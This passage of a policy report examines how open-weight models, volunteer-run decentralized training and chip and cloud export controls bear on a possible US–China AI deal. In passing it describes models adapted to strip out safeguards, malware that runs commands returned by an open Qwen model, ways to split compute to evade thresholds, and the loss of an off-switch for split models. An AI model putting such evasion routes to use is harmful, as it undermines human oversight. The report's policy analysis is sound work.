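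The trial does not prove that AI gives amateurs no help, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The participants were also beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and someone with a biology degree might benefit much more from AI. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

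The trial used closed models with their safety filters off, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for open models. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on general tests, so hobbyists probably had something comparable by the end of 2025. Both kinds have improved a great deal since, and no similar trial with 2026 models is publicly known.

Hacking needs no laboratory, so the result may not apply to it. There is little public evidence of hacking with open models, and most of it is old. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to an open Qwen model through Hugging Face's servers and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the malware to Russian military intelligence, so the user was probably a state. A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but it was a prototype by researchers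 at New York University.

The small number of known misuse cases involving open models is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because most well-documented cases involve closed models, whose developers can monitor their customers. The cases above also predate the jump in hacking ability that alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. If Chinese open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute found, an open model with abilities like those Mythos had in April would have been due between August and November 2026. The wait may be longer, because the institute measured the lag from public releases and Anthropic kept Mythos private.

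### Hosts, copies and criminal law

Hosting sites are the most convenient place to intervene, because most users take whatever is easiest to download. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama, which downloads and runs a model with a single command, are all American. Garcia and colleagues found that 43 percent of the projects mentioned Ollama, while only 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New projects also multiplied once models became easier to install, several months before the surge in models without safeguards. If these companies removed a model, many casual users would probably not look for it elsewhere.

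Washington could order all three to act, but not a Chinese site. Alibaba publishes Qwen on its own host, ModelScope, as well as on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Beijing likewise could not order American sites to act. A joint policy would cover the main hosts in both countries, but a site in a third country could still offer the files.

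On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The Indian Express expects European regulators to look at it too (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026).

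The sale wouldn't give Washington new legal authority, since Hugging Face is already an American company. But Nvidia needs export licences from the US government, so it might cooperate more quickly. It also has a commercial interest in keeping open models available, because people who run them need chips. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models "from every model builder". In July both companies signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open weights, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. They accepted in the letter that developers lose some control after a release, but called for targeted safeguards instead.

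Removing a model from a host gets harder once other users have copied it. Each original model without safeguards had on average 2.4 compressed copies on Hugging Face, usually under other people's accounts. Three accounts made 52 percent of these copies, so a host could slow the spread by watching a handful of users. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies, but further copies of those files remain elsewhere. A banned user can also open a new account.

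Nobody can remove copies that people keep on their own disks or pass to each other directly. In March 2023, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take it down, but it stayed available. Loke and Casper write in The Wire China that such channels are often impossible to monitor. Licences offer little more control. Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to carry looser licences than the models they are based on, sometimes contrary to the original terms.

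Ordinary criminal law still applies to whatever people do with a model. Hacking and fraud are crimes in both the United States and China. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state, including those outside a US–China deal, to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The resolution doesn't mention AI, but it covers an attacker who uses AI.

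Police usually can't act until someone attempts a crime, and by then the harm may be done. Governments could make it illegal to possess certain models, as Britain proposed in 2025 for AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse images. A similar ban on general models without safeguards would be much harder to write, since security researchers use them too. The United States and China could at least share evidence about attacks. They have no extradition treaty, but they have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001.

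### New releases

A joint policy works better on new models than on copies already made, because only one company has to comply before a model is published. American and Chinese companies made the base models for roughly four-fifths of the versions without safeguards that Garcia and colleagues found, so tests required by both governments before release would cover most of what hobbyists now adapt. In 2025, China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, according to Loke and Casper. American officials test some open models after release, including DeepSeek's, but their voluntary programme for reviewing models before release doesn't cover open ones.

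Such a policy could take effect fairly quickly, because hobbyists soon move on to new models. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks. If no better models arrived, hobbyists would presumably use the old ones longer, but they would fall further behind the frontier unless they could train a new base model together.

If the two governments define a dangerous model by its training compute, their limit would miss most of the models that hobbyists use. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. An effective limit on releases would require testing small models for dangerous abilities, especially those distilled from large models that their developers were not allowed to publish.

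## Can volunteers train a large model over the internet, and whose law applies?

Volunteers have trained large language models together over the internet, but the biggest of the well-documented runs used only about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, such groups could in principle give hobbyists new base models to adapt. The two best-documented runs of 2026 each had a named organiser, so some government could start enforcement with that organiser.

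### Why training normally needs one site

Training a large model takes many chips working in sync. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. It calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change to reduce the error. Before the next step can begin, the groups must exchange gradients, average them and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

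Computers training a model together must exchange data for each update. A data centre does this over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one exchange would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training involved about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

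Breakdowns are the other problem, because one faulty chip holds up all the rest. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Meta could replace a machine and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer may withdraw a machine for good, for example to play a game on it.

A company that spreads a run over several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, faces a milder version of these problems. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for this kind of training and "decentralized" for community runs with no central coordinator, but many writers use the two words interchangeably.

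Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about distributed training, despite its title. It describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4, across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, excluding chips, and the network would add less than 1 percent to that. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can control computing power, made the same point to the news site Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even counting what is spread across many locations, so governments can keep track of them.

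### How participants avoid constant communication

Most decentralized runs build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every participant starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting anyone. Participant r ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ, and calculates the total change:

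Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

It compresses this change and shares it. Everyone averages the compressed changes and updates the common model:

new θ = θ − α × average(Δᵣ)

Here α sets how far the model moves, and is often close to 1. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and three participants finish their steps with 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49. The parameter fell by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, an average of 0.02, so with α = 1 every participant starts the next round at 0.48.

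The DiLoCo paper showed that participants could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts communication 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model drift apart and the average of those copies is worse than a single coordinated update. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of machines to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

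### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run of this kind. The organiser, Covenant AI, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens and published the weights in March 2026 under an Apache licence. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, so these volunteers were not typical hobbyists.

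In each round, a participant trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then sent a summary of the changes to its copy of the model. Sending the full changes for a block of 4,096 parameters, at 32 bits each, would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. Participants instead sent only the 64 largest values in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. Each participant also kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to its next summary, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

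The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94 percent of their time computing. Prime Intellect, an American company, had managed 82 percent with INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model with 10 billion parameters.

When anyone can join a training run, participants may submit rubbish or copy someone else's work. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator tests a sample of the submissions on small amounts of data. A good submission should improve the model's predictions, and should help more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The validator then chooses which submissions to use. On average, about 24 participants submitted work in each round and 17 were selected, with a limit of 20. At least 70 contributed at some point. The Bittensor blockchain, a network with its own cryptocurrency, handled coordination and rewards.

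The model is roughly as good as one from 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the base model scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on five of the other six tests. Lidin and colleagues compare it mainly with models of similar size and budget, which is fair for judging the method but makes the model look better than it is. Its chat version scored 40.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Sber reported 75.7 percent on that test for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, though with a different set-up.

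### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research used a different method to train a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters. Few gaming cards could hold a full copy of even this model during training, which takes several times as much memory as the weights alone. Pluralis therefore split the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine just one. Text passes through the first stage on one machine, which sends the result over the internet to a machine with the second stage, and so on to the last. Corrections travel back along the same route.

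The results passing between stages would normally be far too large for home connections. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that machines could send these results at a hundredth of the size without losing information. Machines holding the same stage also averaged 5 percent of their weights with one another every 20 steps, a different 5 percent each time, while training continued.

The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Contributors brought 330 machines, mostly with consumer or workstation graphics cards, though Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Training continued even though machines dropped out 607 times. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s, and its error on the training text stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre. However, the comparison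 covered less than half of the run. It also used the same compression, so it can't show how much compression increased the error.

Volunteers probably supplied less than half of the computing. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, and those machines made up 30 percent of the network's capacity. It also had four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as powerful as its others, the company supplied about 56 percent of the capacity.

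### How far behind the frontier?

The usual formula, 6 × N × D, gives the training compute:

Covenant-72B: 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Pluralis-8B: 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Pluralis measured slightly more, 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, presumably because the formula leaves out some of the computation. The table compares these and two earlier runs with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

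| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times more |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times more |
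| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times more |

More compute didn't always produce a better model. Consilience took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but in Lidin and colleagues' tests it scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would produce, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent.

The table leaves out Prime Intellect's later models because the company adapted them from models trained elsewhere. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped to train Alibaba's QwQ-32B further through reinforcement learning. This work suits the internet because most of the machines only generate attempts at problems and rarely need to exchange weights. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed slightly worse than Alibaba's original. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect started from a model by China's Z.ai and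 did the training in a data centre. A group that works this way depends on Chinese releases as much as hobbyists do.

At $2 an hour for an H100, renting the computing power to train Covenant-72B would have cost about $660,000, and Pluralis-8B about $36,000. An outsider who only wanted a model of this quality could rent a cluster or download a much better Chinese model for free. Decentralized training would matter to a deal only if it grew to use more computing power than outsiders could rent.

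Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had grown about 5-fold. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year. If the largest runs are now around 10²⁷ FLOP, Covenant-72B was about 2,100 times smaller, and closing that gap would take ln(2,100) / ln(4), or about five and a half years. Epoch AI calculated the same wait in December 2025. The table starts from March 2026 and adds a slower case.

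| Decentralized run reaches | If growth stays at 20-fold a year | If growth slows to 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Summer 2028 | Summer 2030 |
| The frontier, growing 5-fold a year | Autumn 2031 | Never |

Epoch AI thinks the engineering problems can be solved, but it doubts that decentralized groups can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research and at its peak could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose members work for money, uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount would buy enough AI computing for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

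Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, leaving room for three to six more years of fast growth. That seems too generous. If decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year, they would use up even a 5,000-fold increase in less than three years, and frontier runs would still be about 40 times larger. On Epoch AI's own figures, decentralized developers may run out of chips before they catch up.

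The comparison with Folding@home also suggests that unpaid volunteers could get to about the EU's threshold. To go much further, organisers would probably have to pay contributors, as Bitcoin does, which requires investors, tokens and exchanges, all of which governments know how to regulate.

Even training runs well short of the frontier could complicate a deal that relies on compute limits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that low-communication methods could weaken rules that apply only above a compute threshold. Rahman recommends chip tracking and whistleblowing, among other remedies, and argues that better registration rules would make evasion much harder to carry out and easier to detect.

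### Who is behind the runs?

The people who run the software in these groups fall under some state's jurisdiction, even when the software is spread across many countries. A state normally has authority over people, companies and machines on its territory, and often over what its citizens do abroad. A student in Ohio who lends a graphics card to a training run is subject to American law wherever the other machines are.

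| Role | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Who decides which contributions count | A validator running Gauntlet | Pluralis, which admits each machine |
| Contributors | At least 70 | 176 operators |
| Storage | Cloudflare | Amazon's S3 |
| Payment | Tokens on Bittensor | None, as far as is known |

The organisers publish the software and also manage the training run. Covenant AI changed the learning rate during the run when participation fell short and again when progress stalled. Pluralis issued each machine a digital credential that soon expired, and could remove a contributor by not renewing it. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A court order to Pluralis, or the loss of the machines that held the first stage, would have stopped the training within days.

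Founders and funders are easy to find too. Alexander Long founded Pluralis, and Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann founded Prime Intellect, all under their own names. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous Research, $20 million for Prime Intellect and $7.6 million for Pluralis.

In July 2024, the Opentensor Foundation, which developed much of Bittensor's software, halted ordinary transactions on the network after thieves stole about $8 million in Bittensor tokens. It could do this even though the network's records are spread over many computers, which makes Bittensor look harder to control. Contributors also usually have to use an exchange that checks identities to sell their tokens for dollars or euros.

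The US government has its most immediate influence through hosting companies. Cloudflare, Amazon and Hugging Face, where Covenant AI published its weights, are all American. The organisers could move to storage in another country, but that would be slower and less convenient.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, which in a collaboration is usually the coordinator, according to the European Commission's guidelines. Covenant-72B was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which a text model normally counts as general-purpose, so Covenant AI would probably have to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Pluralis-8B is below that threshold.

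### What courts have done about software without an owner

No court is known to have ruled on a decentralized training run. The closest cases involve cryptocurrency, where developers have tried for years to build services that nobody owns.

In 2021 the founders of the trading service bZx transferred control of it to the holders of its tokens. One founder had told the community that the transfer would leave the founders unable to comply if regulators asked them to. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the resulting group, Ooki DAO, and the court let it deliver the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023 the court treated the group as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. Nobody appeared for the defence, which limits the ruling's value as a precedent.

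Investors may also be liable. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim that a similar group, Lido DAO, was a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally responsible for the debts. He let the case proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run the group. One was Paradigm, which later led Nous Research's $50 million funding round. Paradigm is safer as an investor in Nous, because shareholders in a company normally risk only what they invested. The ruling is a greater worry for people who hold voting tokens in a training network with no company behind it.

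The Tornado Cash litigation comes closest to the idea of software beyond the law. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily trace it. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure after which nobody, including the developers, could change or remove the main programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

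Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled for them. The sanctions law let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The developers fared worse. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, rejecting his defence that the software ran by itself. He appealed. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent is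 not a crime, so American prosecutors may bring fewer such cases.

A training run is more like the Tornado Cash developers' work than their software. The software needed no further help after 2020, whereas a model in training needs people to supply machines, choose data and repair faults every day. Published weights are closer to the unchangeable software, since nobody can recall them. Even for weights, *Van Loon* offers little protection, because it interprets the word "property" in one American statute. To implement a deal, Congress could ban training or hosting certain models, and the ban would apply whether or not anyone owned them.

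American developers would have a stronger argument under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code. Whether it also protects model weights is unsettled, and lending a graphics card to a training run looks much less like speech than publishing an essay or a program.

### If nobody holds all the weights

Pluralis says no single party ever possessed the full weights of its model. That was true of each contributor, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of each stage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. It wants future models to be impossible to extract from the network, so that contributors can share the income from them. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further by giving each part of a model its own training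 goal, so that it can learn without the other parts, but they have shown this only for a very small model.

If no complete copy of a future network's model existed anywhere, a law against possessing or publishing a dangerous model might not cover any of the network's members. A legislature could close this gap by treating pieces of a model the way EU copyright law treats pieces of a film. In *Mircom* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that BitTorrent users who knowingly share pieces of a film are making it available to the public, even though each piece is useless alone. Criminal law would be harder to apply, because prosecutors generally have to show that a contributor knew what the group was doing, and someone who installed a program to help "open AI" may not have known.

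Splitting the weights would also make the model easier to switch off in one respect. Anyone with a full downloaded copy of a model can run it for years, whatever happens to its developer, but a split model works only while the network does. If every machine with the third stage went offline, and nobody had saved a copy of that stage, the model would be lost. A government could force this fairly easily if most of those machines were on its territory, but hardly at all if hundreds of copies of each stage were spread across dozens of countries.

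Kryś and colleagues count the loss of an off-switch among the main risks of decentralized AI, in both training and use. They also noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized. Pluralis has since said it wants a system that can work without central coordination. If it succeeds, a court that wanted to stop a training run would have to pursue the contributors one by one.

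## Can control of chips and cloud computing bind everyone else?

Nearly everyone who trains a large model outside the United States and China, from Mistral's engineers to the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B, uses American-designed chips. The US government can therefore limit who trains the largest models without a treaty, as long as a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea follow its rules. Chip controls do little to stop people from running or adapting a downloaded model, because doing so takes few chips.

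### Where an AI chip comes from

Nvidia's engineers design a chip in California, using design software mostly from American companies. TSMC makes it in Taiwan with ASML's machines, which draw the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Japanese companies supply the chemicals that react to this light and the machines that spread them. TSMC then packages the chip with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea and supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. The table gives rough market shares for 2025.

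| Stage | Main suppliers | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 60% of installed AI computing power |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Machines that coat and develop the silicon | Tokyo Electron | Japan | About 90% |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others | Japan | About 90% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
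| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | About 80% |

No one outside the deal could make an advanced AI chip alone. South Korea comes closest, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and memory, but its factories depend on equipment from ASML and American companies. The United States can't make one alone either, so a US–China deal that relied on chip controls would need the cooperation of states that hadn't signed it.

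Washington has usually got that cooperation, though it had to negotiate. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023, after months of American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of other chipmaking tools. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory and two new rules covering foreign-made products, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Washington exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls, but not from South Korea.

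Those restrictions were all directed at China. Asking the Dutch to help restrict a French company would be a much bigger request, especially since ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral in 2025. At a meeting in December 2026, the two companies pledged to build European computing capacity for advanced models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Ursula von der Leyen complained at the same meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year.

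### What China could withhold

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets and lasers of chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese export licence, and that it would examine sales for advanced chips case by case. China suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

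Rare earths are a poor tool for restraining a single developer. A shortage would hurt TSMC and Nvidia as much as the developer training the forbidden model, who could keep using the chips it already had.

China could contribute more by refusing to sell its own AI chips to developers that Washington had cut off. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Each is equivalent to roughly 0.8 of an H100, so the total would be 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's existing stock. Chinese customers want most of them, but a foreign developer would need only a few thousand to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

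Washington already claims some authority over the use of Chinese chips abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside China, risked breaking US export law, because Huawei's suppliers had probably used American technology. Beijing protested, but a developer in Brazil or Malaysia that wanted to keep buying from Nvidia might well take the warning seriously.

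China could also control models directly. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. If it added the weights of its most capable models, Chinese companies would need permission to publish them. That would restrict hobbyists whom chip controls don't affect, but only from getting models that haven't yet been released.

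### One shipment, from factory to buyer

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 Nvidia servers, with eight chips each, for a data centre in Johor. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds the servers, and a ship carries them to Malaysia. US law applies to the goods at every step, even though they never enter the United States.

US chip controls reach other countries partly through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made chips above a certain performance level if their maker used American technology or a plant with American equipment, and every advanced chip factory has such equipment. A chip remains under US control after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

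The seller then needs an American licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. If the buyer's ultimate parent were an American company, the seller wouldn't need a licence but would have to report each sale to the US government the following month. The seller must also find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use.

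The buyer's duties continue after delivery. If it later rents a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, that change of use needs an American licence, even if the buyer has never dealt with anyone in the United States. Reselling the hardware to a company in Thailand also needs a licence.

American officials can't arrest anyone in Johor, but they can fine companies that do business in the United States, put the buyer on the Entity List, which bars it from American technology, and refuse it the next generation of chips. Commerce has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such threats work best on a buyer that wants more chips, and less well on a developer that already has all it needs for one forbidden training run.

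### The rules since November 2026

The United States began restricting advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later required licences for about 40 countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers, with exemptions for close allies and for small orders such as those from universities. It also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

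The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

| Buyer or user | Is a licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and other states under US arms embargoes, wherever they operate | Yes |
| Buyers in about 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia | Yes |
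| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (new) | Yes, unless the ultimate parent is American |
| Buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, with approval presumed; none for listed companies |
| Buyers in most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India | No |
| Any foreign data centre that rents substantial computing to companies in the first row (new) | Yes |

The count of about 40 comes from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and may include the Emirates and some of the embargoed states. BIS will judge applications under both new requirements case by case, but it hasn't published the criteria it will use for data centres.

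The rule also makes it harder for outsiders to replace Nvidia's chips with their own. A chip manufacturer such as TSMC now needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to any destination unless Washington has approved or authorised the chip's designer. Designers from outside a group of allied countries and Taiwan can't qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this immediately affects Israel.

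For a US–China deal, the most important row in the table is the one for sales that need no licence. If the Malaysian company's order had come from a French company, the seller would only have had to check for Chinese customers, and the French company could then have trained a model of any size. American chip controls depend mainly on where the buyer is and which country its owners or customers come from. So to enforce a limit on training, Washington would have to add a condition on what the buyer does with the chips.

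The November rule offers a precedent, since it already makes a licence depend on how a data centre uses its machines. It also formally repealed the control on model weights, so Washington gave up one written rule for restricting models while tightening its control of chips.

### Renting instead of buying

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure services, and they rent to developers almost everywhere. The Emirates' Falcon 180B was trained on machines rented from Amazon. Chinese companies are customers too. Before November they could use advanced chips that they weren't allowed to buy by renting them in third countries, including several in South-East Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

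Lawyers disagree about whether American export law covers renting out computing power. BIS used to advise that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the new rule.

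BIS gets around the problem by regulating the chips. It treats a data centre's decision to start serving a restricted customer as a new transfer of the chips inside it. The export-control statute exempts the agency from most ordinary court review, so a challenge would be hard to win even if WilmerHale's doubts are justified.

The licence requirement starts when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

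989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 H100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. They could also run 21 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once. The limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre, but the company could still easily use or fine-tune existing models there.

Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies. The rule also covers indirect customers. A Singaporean company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese firm counts as serving that firm, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

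Customers from most of Europe, India or South Korea face no such limit, and American cloud companies have no general duty to check what these customers train. A 2023 executive order by President Biden provided for identity checks on foreign customers, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies use billing records to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. The companies would not need to look at the customer's data.

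*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a customer could split its work among several providers to stay below such a threshold. That might work for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100-hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours, and few companies have that much computing to rent out. Most of them are American, and they would notice an order that large.

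### Coalitions built against China

The United States has also organised its suppliers into Pax Silica, the coalition that India joined in February. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration with Washington in December 2025. The State Department said then that the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance to apply pressure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union were among those that joined later, and the coalition had 24 signatories by November 2026 (The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains*).

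On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting AI technology, ports, energy and data networks as a shared task and to set up working groups. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mentions cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. It contains no common list of controlled goods and no limit on any AI model.

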